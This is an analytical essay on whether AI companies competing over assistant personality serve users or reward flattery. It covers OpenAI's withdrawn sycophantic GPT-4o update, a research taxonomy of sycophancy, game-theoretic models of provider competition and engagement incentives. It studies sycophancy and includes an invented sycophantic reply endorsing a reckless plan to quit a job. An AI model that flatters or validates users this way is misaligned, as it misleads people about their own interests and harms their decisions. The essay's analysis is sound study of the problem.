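# Does market competition over AI personality serve users or reward flattery?

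## What does it mean for AI companies to compete on personality?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks through ordinary conversation. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Each has a personality, meaning a stable manner of responding, such as how warm or blunt it is, how much it jokes and how readily it disagrees. (The word implies nothing about an inner life.) Companies choose this manner and keep revising it, partly hoping people will like it enough to stay, so they now compete on personality as well as on accuracy, speed and price.

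Some people expect this competition to produce pluralism, with assistants that differ in character and users who can pick the one that suits them. Others expect a race toward flattery, in which each company gains by pleasing users more than its rivals do, but users end up worse off.

### How a company makes a personality

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the more detailed public accounts of how a company trains a model. OpenAI starts from a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text and has no settled manner. Engineers first train it on example answers, written by people or existing models, that show the behaviour they want.

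The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model responds to prompts, the company scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each score, called a reward signal, measures some quality of the response. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

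The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals themselves. In an invented example, a blunt reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a gushing reply to the same message scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight, the blunt reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the gushing reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model toward gushing even if nobody at the company decided that it should gush.

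Some of an assistant's personality comes from outside training. A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, can change an assistant's manner without retraining. Companies can also change it quickly. When OpenAI wanted to correct ChatGPT's behaviour fast in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, whereas restoring the previous model took about 24 hours. Memory, which lets an assistant draw on a user's earlier conversations, can make its manner differ from one user to the next. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

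Users also have some control over personality. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, people could already give ChatGPT custom instructions in the spring of 2025, and the company planned to let them choose from several default personalities. It reasoned that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." The default still matters a great deal because people who never open the settings will get it.

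### Where users' approval enters

Users' approval affects both the training of a model and the decision to release it.

User feedback enters training through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI used those clicks as an additional reward signal for an update to GPT‑4o, then a ChatGPT model. It withdrew the update within days, in April 2025, because the result was too sycophantic. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was good or that it was agreeable, and the click doesn't show which.

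Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new version, and it compares their behavior with that of users who keep the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and "usage patterns." OpenAI does not define that phrase or mention retention, the share of users who come back, though retention would be an obvious measure to include. User approval is one of several inputs, since OpenAI also runs automated tests of ability, safety checks, and informal trials in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use.

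A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a reaction to one answer, and presumably only a minority of users click. A side-by-side comparison shows which answer looked better when the person read it. Usage figures cover a longer period, but they only count visits and messages, and people may return to an assistant because it solved a problem or because they enjoy talking to it. All of these measures are taken early, so they are unlikely to change if someone follows bad advice and regrets it six months later.

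### What a liked personality earns

What a company gains from a likeable assistant depends on who pays. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so the company gains when she renews, while an extra hour of chat uses computing power and brings in no direct revenue. With advertising, every additional conversation is another chance to show an ad. Developers who build products on a model pay by usage, and the default personality probably matters less to them because they commonly write their own system prompts. In a contract with a business, the employer pays for an assistant that its staff use.

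OpenAI has all four kinds of income, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and advertising supports the free tier of a product with more than a billion weekly users. The ads launched in February 2026, and the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. At the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may be a seasonal peak. OpenAI projected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, so even at that pace ads would bring in less than a tenth as much, though this is a rough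 comparison between a recent pace and a full year.

Google appears to be heading the same way. It already shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and extended them to ten more countries in October 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The separate Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, by Google's count (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google sells subscriptions to the app and has been steering people toward the more expensive ones, including by announcing that its $5 plan would lose the stronger Pro models (Bhatia, 2026, *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13*). Google had said repeatedly that it had no plans for ads in the app, but it later advertised for an engineering director to "bring advertising to the Gemini app." Schwartz (2026) described the listing in early December,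 in *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini*, and adds that Microsoft has run ads in Copilot since 2024.

Anthropic is the exception among these four. Its stock-market filing shows $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In *Claude is a space to think*, the company gave two reasons for not running ads. The first is that an advertiser's interest could influence the answers. The second is that even ads kept separate from the answers reward a company for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product, when the most useful conversation might be a short one.

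Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an ad-free assistant against rivals that carry ads. OpenAI promises that its ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them, which addresses the first of Anthropic's reasons but not the second. Dropping ads does not remove the reward for pleasing people, since someone may renew a subscription because they enjoy the assistant's compliments.

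### What sycophancy is

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users more than the facts or their interests warrant. Flattery strictly means only the unearned praise, but in the phrase "race toward flattery" it means sycophancy as a whole. An invented exchange shows how sycophancy differs from warmth. A user writes: "I made $400 selling candles last month, so I'm quitting my job on Friday. My rent is $1,500 and I have no savings. Good plan, right?"

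A candid assistant might reply: "No. $400 doesn't cover your rent. Keep the job until the candles do."

A warm assistant might reply: "Four hundred dollars from something you make by hand is a real start, and I can see why you want to do it full time. It won't pay the rent yet, though. I'd keep the job until it does, and I'm happy to help you plan the months in between."

A sycophantic one might reply: "You're right, it's a great plan. If you feel ready, you are ready. You clearly have a head for business."

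The candid and warm replies give the same advice in different tones. The sycophantic reply gives different advice and leaves out the rent.

That reply also contains three kinds of sycophancy: agreement ("You're right"), validation ("if you feel ready, you are ready") and praise ("a head for business"). These correspond roughly to the taxonomy in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which was drawn from 70 papers on the subject. The taxonomy classifies behaviour first by whether it concerns the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (traits or emotions), and then by whether it is explicit or implicit. The table puts these categories under the everyday words above and gives the number of papers that dealt with each; one paper can count in several cells.

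| Kind | Explicit form | Implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on facts | Drops a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Agreement on opinions | Adopts the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Selects evidence, or omits alternatives, in the user's favour (16) |
| Praise | Flatters the user's ability, character or work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers its standards (1) |
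| Validation | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) | Comforts the user and avoids feedback that might hurt (5) |

Researchers have mostly studied the top left corner, where an answer key exists and scoring is easy. Personal advice has no answer key, and much of what worries critics happens there. Sycophancy about a user's actions, outlook or self-image, rather than about a factual claim, is usually called social sycophancy. It appears across the table and includes praise, validation and much of the agreement on opinions. The reply to the candle seller is mostly social sycophancy, since she got no facts wrong.

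The behaviours in the implicit column are harder to police. If the sentences about the rent and about keeping the job were deleted from the warm reply above, nothing left in it would be false or call the plan a good one, but the user would probably still quit on Friday. Specialists disagree on whether that counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. But the specialists rated agreement almost the same whether the assistant sided with the user openly (1.13) or through selective framing (1.20).

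Individual experts also differed considerably on any given behaviour, even though 94% of them called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. So a company can truthfully report less sycophancy of one kind while another persists. For the same reason, two tests can rank the same model at opposite ends. There is some evidence that the kinds are also distinct inside the models. Ye and colleagues cite work in which Daniel Vennemeyer and co-authors turned agreement and praise up or down independently.

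The word "sycophant" usually suggests someone who flatters for personal gain. Most recent research leaves out the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because nobody can observe an intention behind it. Among the experts surveyed, 89% named training on human preferences as the main cause, and about three quarters thought that users prefer sycophantic responses.

### What would count as serving users

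Whether a company serves its users by giving them the personalities they prefer depends on what "serving" means, and people on the two sides of the dispute often mean different things by it.

Serving users can mean giving them what they enjoy now. The candle seller may well like the sycophantic reply best on the night she reads it, and a thumbs-up would record that accurately. It can also mean giving users what they would endorse on reflection. She might not want the assistant to talk to her that way if she knew how it arrived at its answer and what it left out. Or it can mean improving users' lives, which for her includes things like whether she can pay the rent in three months and whether the business survives.

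Enjoying an answer, being glad of it later and benefiting from it often go together, as they do for many people who get a straight answer. But any combination of the three is possible. A user might run out of money after acting on an AI's encouragement and still say, sincerely, that she was glad of it.

Companies can easily measure the first of these but can hardly measure the others. After withdrawing its update in 2025, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That moves closer to the second meaning but falls short of it, because someone can be satisfied with an assistant for years without learning what it kept from her. Most of the evidence about how users' lives go lies outside the chat, where the company does not see it.

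A defender of competition can argue that users have a better claim than any company or regulator to decide what is good for them, and that they exercise that claim when they choose an assistant. A critic can accept this principle and still object that users base their choice partly on what the assistant has been telling them about themselves.

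## How could competition give users assistants that suit them?

People want different things from an assistant, so any single personality will suit some of them badly. If companies offer different ones, each person can choose, and can switch if the choice turns out badly. Users can also paste one assistant's answer into a rival and ask what is wrong with it, so a company that misleads its users runs some risk of exposure. Since 2025, computer scientists have formalized part of this argument for pluralism as theorems, which make its assumptions easier to see.

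### People want different things

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave the company's version of the argument in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, when it released its GPT‑5.1 models in November 2025. She reported that some users want extremely direct and neutral responses, while others want empathy and conversation. Most want both at different times, with more empathy about health or relationships and more directness for search. She repeated OpenAI's earlier point that no single default suits everyone, and the company now offered seven alternatives to the default, including candid, quirky and cynical. Simo accepted that eight personalities still fall short of human variety, but she thought millions of differing ChatGPTs would be "far better than us deciding" how one should sound for everyone.

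OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who wants something like a lab assistant and a person caring for an elderly relative who wants a supportive tone. It calls the resulting differences "very much by design." It also argues that customisation works best when people can see why an assistant responds as it does, and says the published Model Spec can help them tell a bug from a deliberate choice.

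OpenAI sells this customisation, and choosing among one company's options gives users less freedom than choosing among companies. A comment under Simo's post gives a small example of choosing among companies. The commenter found that pushback can become paternalism when there is work to finish, and thought Gemini was the most objective assistant when pushback was welcome.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more philosophical case in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they were giving their own opinions. They doubt that reasonable people would agree on a single ethics given enough time and information. If disagreement will persist, an assistant should fit the norms of the place where people use it. Some groups value bluntness as honesty, while others expect indirectness and care for people's dignity, so an assistant trained on only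 one group's norms will seem rude or obtuse to others. They want communities to customise AI systems and several centres of authority to govern them, rather than simply a free market.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how far preferences differ by surveying 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked a favourite from four responses to each. The researchers had prepared three of the four so that two leaned toward opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, and one struck a balance. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned each way. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading language models. In English, nearly all the models' responses were secular and emphasised self-expression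 over security, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The survey is about values more than manner, but the two overlap. One person who tells an assistant about a bereavement may want a reply that mentions faith, while another may find it intrusive. The result supports the pluralists' premise that tastes differ, but it casts doubt on their conclusion, because competing developers had produced 21 models with similar leanings.

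### A game with one user

Although users' tastes differ, self-interested companies won't necessarily cater to them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) proves a result that suggests they could. In its model, a user named Alice has to make a decision, and several AI providers know things that would help her. Each provider has its own aims, which may differ greatly from hers.

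The game starts when each provider commits to a conversation rule, a fixed way of replying to anything Alice might write. This represents training and releasing a model. In the version closest to a consumer market, Alice then works out which provider's rule would serve her best on average and chooses that provider. She talks to its model, forms a view of the facts and acts. Her payoff, or utility, depends on her action and the facts. Each provider's payoff also depends on them, even if she used another provider's model.

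Providers choose their rules with one another in mind. The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs. It also needs a condition that the paper calls market alignment. Write u for Alice's utility and U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of the k providers. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

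u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

with an error of at most ε for every action and every state of the facts. No provider needs to want what Alice wants. Some mixture of their aims has to.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system aims at good treatment but also favours its owner's drug. Each drug has only one maker, so when one company gains a prescription, another loses it. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging their systems' aims cancels the favouritism and leaves the aim of good treatment, which the doctor shares.

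Under this condition, Alice's utility in every equilibrium is at least what she would get from a perfectly aligned model, minus 2ε. The proof is short:

1. Suppose she gets less than that. Any provider could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would use. Alice would then pick that provider, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider had switched.
2. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each one's utility under the aligned rule is no higher than its utility now.
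3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the provider's weight and add them up. Because no weight is negative, the inequalities keep their direction.
4. By the market alignment condition, each side of the total is within ε of Alice's own utility (give or take the constant, which cancels). So the aligned rule can beat her present situation by at most 2ε, which contradicts the starting assumption.

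Put the other way round, if Alice could do much better, at least one provider would profit from serving her better.

Even when providers have different aims, users can lose out if the providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who initially believes a defendant has a 2/3 chance of being guilty. The prosecutor always prefers conviction, the defence lawyer always prefers acquittal, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer does best by calling all innocent clients and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge's average utility is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. When the lawyers respond to each other, every equilibrium gives the judge the full 2.

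### Opposed aims cancel and shared aims do not

Whether the condition holds depends on how the companies' aims differ from the user's. Take an invented market with two companies and a user who wants accuracy (A) and kindness (K) in equal measure. Company 1 values accuracy plus sales of a product X (call them S). Company 2 values kindness but loses when X sells, perhaps because it has a competing product:

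U₁ = A + S
U₂ = K − S
U₁ + U₂ = A + K

The sum is exactly what the user wants, so competition serves her even though neither company has her aims.

Now suppose that both companies also value the time she spends chatting (T), and that she gains nothing from long chats as such. Time counts as one of her actions because she decides when to stop. The sum becomes A + K + 2T. Other weights do not help, since the general mixture is

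w₁A + w₂K + (w₁ − w₂)S + (w₁ + w₂)T

The sales term disappears when the weights are equal, but the time term disappears only when both weights are zero, which also removes accuracy and kindness. Biases cancel only when they are opposed, so a shared bias remains. This can matter even if neither company values flattery in itself, as long as flattery keeps people talking.

The condition would hold again if a third company had the opposite bias. If it valued A + K − 2T, the three companies' objectives would add up to 2A + 2K. A company that charges a flat subscription fee could have this bias, because long chats raise its costs without raising its revenue.

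The user's possible loss also depends on the size of the bias the companies share. Let A, K and T each run from 0 to 1, and let the user's utility be the average of A and K. If each company gives chat time a weight of 0.05, the average of the two companies' aims differs from her utility by 0.05T, which is at most 0.05. The constant c can offset half of that maximum, so ε is 0.025 and she loses at most 0.05 compared with an aligned model. If the weight is 1, the limit on her loss is the full range of her utility, so the guarantee doesn't protect her.

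Users can still do well when the guarantee is empty, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Collina and colleagues point out that their proof uses it only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under the aligned rule. Competition can also help users in a way that their theorem doesn't cover. In their game, providers care about what Alice does, not whether she chooses them. Suppose instead that each of two companies cares only about time spent on its own product, while Alice wants short answers. If one company pads its answers, the other can win her over by padding slightly less, and this continues until neither pads at all. Alice gets what she wants even though no mixture of the companies' aims matches hers. But she has to recognise padding, because if she mistook it for thoroughness, the same competition would make the answers longer.

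### Do the aims of real models differ enough?

Companies might also satisfy the condition by accident. If each sincerely tries to give users what they want but makes its own random errors, the errors tend to cancel out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many providers would be enough. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the facts, an ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 415 providers. It is conservative, and fewer would often be enough, but the consumer market has only a handful of large companies. Their errors may also not be independent if they train on similar data and learn from similar clicks.

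The paper's tests are more encouraging. In one, a language model stood in for the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios, while 100 reworded versions of its instructions stood in for imperfect providers. The best mixture of the 100, using non-negative weights, had an error 52% lower than that of the best single provider. In a similar test on people's film ratings, the improvement was about 75%. A simple average did badly, so the weights matter. The paper also reports simulations of small markets with up to six providers. The user did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant gain, so if this holds outside the simulations, pluralism would not need hundreds of companies.

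These tests show that mixtures can beat single models when the models err in different directions. Zhang and colleagues found models erring in the same direction, and a mixture of such models still errs in that direction. Their evidence is indirect, because it concerns what models say by default and the theorem concerns what companies want. It also shows that models can give more varied answers than they do by default. When the researchers asked a model for four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. A company that wanted to serve the people current defaults miss could probably do so cheaply.

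### Many users who disagree

Alice is one person, or many people who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to users who want different things and compares two kinds of market. In a personalised market, a company can use a different conversation rule for each user, for example through a chatbot with accounts and memory. In an anonymous market, each company has one rule for everybody, as when it publishes a model for anyone to download.

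They also define two conditions, which again need to hold only approximately. Weak Market Alignment has two parts:

- Each company's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each user, and each term depends only on what that user does and on the facts.
- For each user, some non-negative mixture of the companies' terms for her matches her own utility. This is the one-user condition again, applied to each person in turn.

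Strong Market Alignment requires each company's utility to be a weighted sum of users' utilities, with no negative weights and with every user given a positive weight by at least one company. A company can give some users more weight than others, but it never gains by making one user worse off while the rest stay the same. The drug companies fail this test because each gains when a doctor prescribes its drug to a patient who needed a different one, though they can still pass the weak version.

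With personalisation, Weak Market Alignment is enough for every user, in every equilibrium, to do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. The earlier proof works for each user separately because a company can treat one person better without affecting the others. Only some of the companies have to satisfy the condition. The aligned model in this comparison may use only information that all of those companies have, so users aren't guaranteed to learn something that only one company knows.

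Without personalisation, the guarantee can fail completely. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, two users need the same piece of information. Company 1 gains 1 point if user 1 acts on it and 2 points if user 2 stays ignorant. Company 2 gains the same points with the users swapped. In an anonymous market, telling one user means telling both. If both companies withhold the information, each scores 2. A company that shared it would score only 1, so neither does, and both users stay ignorant.

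In a personalised market, company 1 can gain a point by privately telling user 1 what they need to know, and company 2 can do the same with user 2. Both users are then informed, but each company ends up with 1 point instead of the 2 it would have had if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this with a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, who showed that competing firms can drive one another's prices down to cost when they can set a separate price for each customer.

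An anonymous market can still serve users well if Strong Market Alignment holds. If one rule, such as telling everyone everything the company knows, is best for every user, companies that gain only when their users do will want to adopt it. Where no single rule suits everyone, a company can use the first exchange to find out what kind of user it has and then respond accordingly, which works nearly as well if losing one exchange matters little. But a new user's arrival can ruin outcomes for existing users in an anonymous market, even if the condition held before, whereas existing users in a personalised market keep their guarantee.

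To test whether real preferences meet the two conditions, the authors used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers that people and language models gave to American opinion surveys. They treated demographic groups as the users and the models as the companies. A group's utility from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's utility was the probability it assigned to that answer.

Mixtures of models fitted the groups better than any single model, and adding models improved the fit. Among political groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to fit. Strong Market Alignment fitted worse, with errors 30–40% larger. Its guarantee also weakens sharply if every company gives some group little weight. With a single model, the factor that multiplies the error for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or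 two more models cut this factor by orders of magnitude.

This is decent evidence that variety among models helps, but we can learn little from it about flattery. The models were not competing for users, and the experiment measured average error, while the theorems depend on the worst case. A bigger problem is that the utility measure counts people as better off the closer they come to the answer their own group already favours, so an assistant that agreed with everybody's opinions would score well.

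### What users would have to know and do

The theorems make strong assumptions about users. In the many-user game, each person picks the provider that is best for her, gets the most out of the conversation and then takes the best action given what she has learned. In a variant of the one-user game, Alice can make some mistakes, but she still chooses better actions more often than worse ones and reads the evidence correctly. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized" and list these abilities among its assumptions.

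A business can try several assistants on the same tasks, score the results and sign a contract with the winner. The candle seller from the earlier example is in a much weaker position. To know which assistant serves her best, she would have to compare how her life goes after following each one's advice, and she will follow only one. She can judge the conversation itself, and there is some evidence that people don't simply prefer more praise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that participants rated a more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable. But it is easier for her to recognize excessive praise than to notice that an answer left out the rent.

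Simo wrote in her post that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might think about making him always agree with her, though it is clear why that would be a bad idea. The theorems exclude this problem because they define "utility" as what is actually good for Alice and assume she always chooses accordingly. A real user might choose an assistant that always agrees with her. Personalisation would then help companies give her what she asks for, but the proof that it benefits her would no longer apply.

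Users also have to be able to switch providers easily, and in the games they lose nothing by doing so. According to Simo, many paying subscribers call better memory one of the most valuable parts of ChatGPT. A rival starts without those memories unless the user can bring them along, so the personalisation that helps users in the theorem may also make them reluctant to leave. Personalisation also makes assistants harder to compare, because a published review is less useful to other people when the assistant adapts to each user.

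Finally, the games assume that a company's rule stays fixed once users have chosen. Trained models stay fixed for a while, but a company can rewrite a system prompt overnight. A user who picked the most candid assistant in March may have a different one by May, and she would have to notice the change before she could leave in response. The companies' aims may also shift, whereas in the theorems competition changes only their behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes experiments suggesting that optimising models for success in a market can itself make them misaligned.

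## How could competition push companies toward flattery?

The theorems about Alice assume that she picks whichever assistant is best for her. People who expect a race toward flattery think that real users often won't, and that companies will adapt to the choices users actually make. Their argument has four steps:

1. People reward an assistant for pleasing them now, by clicking thumbs-up, writing another message or renewing a subscription.
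2. The harm from flattery comes later, and people may never connect it with the assistant.
3. Companies can measure the reward but not the harm, so they train and select models on the reward.
4. A company that stays candid while its rivals flatter loses users to them, so even a company that would prefer candour comes under pressure to flatter.

Only the last step requires competition. If the others hold, a company without rivals might flatter its users too.

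### Who makes the argument

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why companies measure the wrong thing. Even if a company asked users weeks later whether its advice had helped, it would struggle to tell which of many replies were responsible for the result, so training relies on quick ratings. Tests that score one conversation at a time also miss harm that builds up over many. *Position* argues that revenue and retention targets add to the problem because they reward continued use.

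Their argument is mostly about measurement, while the blogger Sean Goedecke puts more weight on rivalry in *The case for regulating AI companions*. He wrote it after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. At the time, GPT‑4o was the free default in ChatGPT, and another model, o3, served people who wanted help with code or research. Goedecke found GPT‑4o much more sycophantic than o3. He thought this made commercial sense, since flattery appeals to newcomers and casual chatters but makes a professional tool less useful. xAI had just added flirtatious "companions" to its chatbot, Grok, and Goedecke guessed that if the companions made money, OpenAI would not leave that market to xAI. He called this a race to the bottom and wanted regulation to stop it.

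Goedecke inferred the motive from the audience, whereas OpenAI attributed GPT‑4o's behaviour to training on users' clicks. Goedecke also exempted Google and Anthropic because their users were mostly developers, but Google's Gemini app now has a mass audience.

David Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, predicts that as competition intensifies, developers may feel compelled to put engagement and market share ahead of honesty. He ran 2,400 conversations in which a simulated user objected to a model's first answer, and had another language model judge whether the reply contained flattery. Some models flattered the user in around 10% of replies and others in more than half, and newer models tended to flatter more than older ones. Competition could explain this trend, but so could each company training more on user ratings without regard to its rivals. However, Conlon and Schwardmann compared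 how 54 models responded to requests for advice and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024.

Some users have reached the same conclusion as the critics. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep them engaged and attract subscribers. Others blamed the training process or users themselves.

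### Two companies and 100 users

To see how the last step could work, suppose two equally good companies share 100 users. If only one flatters, it gets 70 of them. If both flatter or neither does, each gets 50. Every user gains 10 points of real benefit from a candid assistant and 7 from a flattering one.

| | B is candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| A is candid | A 50, B 50; total benefit 1,000 | A 30, B 70; total benefit 790 |
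| A flatters | A 70, B 30; total benefit 790 | A 50, B 50; total benefit 700 |

A and B each get 20 more users by flattering, whatever the other does, so both flatter. Each ends up with 50 users, the same as if both had been candid, but the users lose a total of 300 points. Neither company can fix this alone, because the first to become candid again would fall from 50 users to 30.

The companies' decisions don't depend on the benefits of 10 and 7. If flattery gave users only 1 point, the companies would still flatter as long as users kept choosing it. Harm affects the outcome only if users notice it and leave.

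The companies themselves lose nothing in this version. Suppose instead that flattery brings complaints and bad press that cost a company as much as losing five users. Each company would still gain by flattering, ending up with the equivalent of 65 users instead of 50 if the other didn't flatter, and 45 instead of 30 if it did. But if both flattered, each would end up with 45 instead of the 50 they would have had if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies would be better off under a rule that stopped them both from flattering.

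Now suppose users dislike flattery, and a lone flatterer gets only 40 of the 100 users. A company that starts flattering loses 10, and if both flatter, the first to stop gains 10. Both companies therefore stay candid, and the same competition protects users. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) proves a similarly hopeful result for companies that compete on the accuracy of their predictions. If two companies start from the same model, competition leaves users at least as well off as before.

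With two equal companies, the outcome depends on whether more than half of users would choose the flattering assistant over the other. Flattery also comes in degrees. If most people prefer a moderate amount, both companies will settle on that amount. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to it, since their participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy but did not necessarily dislike sycophancy itself. The amount people prefer could still be more than is good for them.

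### When some users want candour

Real users differ in what they want, so suppose 60 of the 100 want flattery and 40 want candour. If both companies flatter, they get 50 users each, because neither offers an alternative to those who want candour. A company that switched to candour would attract only those 40, so both keep flattering.

If three companies all flatter, each gets about 33 users, so one of them can gain by serving the 40 who want candour. The other two then have 30 each. Neither will switch to candour, because two candid companies would split the 40 and get 20 each. If candour really is worth 10 points to everyone and flattery 7, adding the third company raises the total benefit from 700 to 820.

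More rivals can therefore create a niche for candour, as the pluralists hope. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites Raghavan's related 2024 finding that competing generative models tend to produce similar content and that stronger competition can counteract this. But the 60 users who want flattery still get it, however many companies enter. With ten companies, four would be candid and six would flatter. The niche also has to be large enough. If only 10 users in 100 wanted candour, serving them would beat taking an equal share of the whole market only once there were eleven companies.

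A company can also offer both kinds of assistant. If A does so while B only flatters, A gets all 40 users who want candour and half of the other 60, for a total of 70. B then has a strong reason to copy A, so two companies are enough to serve both groups. OpenAI's pairing of GPT‑4o with o3, as Goedecke described it, resembles this. Anderson and colleagues go further and propose that every provider offer a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being and is willing to challenge them. Because the mode would be optional, it would mainly reach people who already know they want to be challenged.

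### Would a monopolist flatter less?

*Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reports that scholars disagree about whether competition encourages manipulative design. Some blame a lack of competition, which leaves consumers without alternatives. Others blame fierce competition, because companies that don't exploit people's biases lose out to those that do.

In the example above, a single company with all 100 users could not gain more users by flattering, but it could still have a reason to flatter. If flattered users sent 12 messages a day instead of 10, and the company showed an ad with each, it would show 1,200 ads a day instead of 1,000.

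*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with what an algorithm offers, but whose impulses determine how long she stays. The algorithm, which has no competitors, learns from her behaviour and offers whatever will hold her longest. One example is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating the user's feelings, even though this delays her progress.

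A user can steer the algorithm by turning down tempting offers now to get better ones later. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead, and if she doesn't, the algorithm steers her instead. Shirali finds that she needs much less foresight when she can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that she isn't interested.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) compares a monopoly with competition. In its model, platforms are free, earn money from users' attention, and choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once someone has joined, each extra minute is harder to resist. Competition pushes addictiveness down because users with alternatives can refuse a bad service, but it also pushes addictiveness up because each platform can take time from its rivals by being more addictive than they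 are.

The balance depends on how much attention the user has to give. In an example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, spending an amount of attention a on a service with addictiveness d is worth

1 − e^−(a − d)

to her, and each unit of attention costs her 0.5. With one platform and no addictiveness, she would choose to spend about 0.69 units. Solving the example for two different limits on her attention gives these results:

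| Most attention she can give | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | Her net benefit with one | Her net benefit with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

When the limit is 0.6, a monopolist already gets all of the user's attention, so it gains nothing from addictiveness. The model assumes that a company won't make its service worse if it gains nothing by doing so. Two platforms compete for shares of her time, and she ends up worse off than under the monopolist. When the limit is 1.0, a monopolist has more time to win, so it makes the service worse until it is barely worth joining for her. Competition helps her in this case because she can leave one platform for the other.

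By the same reasoning, competition creates the incentive to flatter if flattery mainly moves users from one assistant to another. If flattery mainly makes people chat for longer in total, a monopolist has that incentive too, and may act on it more. This second effect is probably substantial, because assistants are still gaining users and taking time from other activities, so less competition would not end flattery.

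In the model, users can join several platforms at once. If they could join only one, competing platforms would have to drop addictiveness altogether to attract them, so competition should do more good among people who stick to one assistant. Users in the model also know how addictive each service is before they join. But many people who enjoy flattery won't recognise it as a defect, so they won't avoid an assistant because of it. Competition would then lose the restraining effect it has in the model.

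### What newspapers suggest

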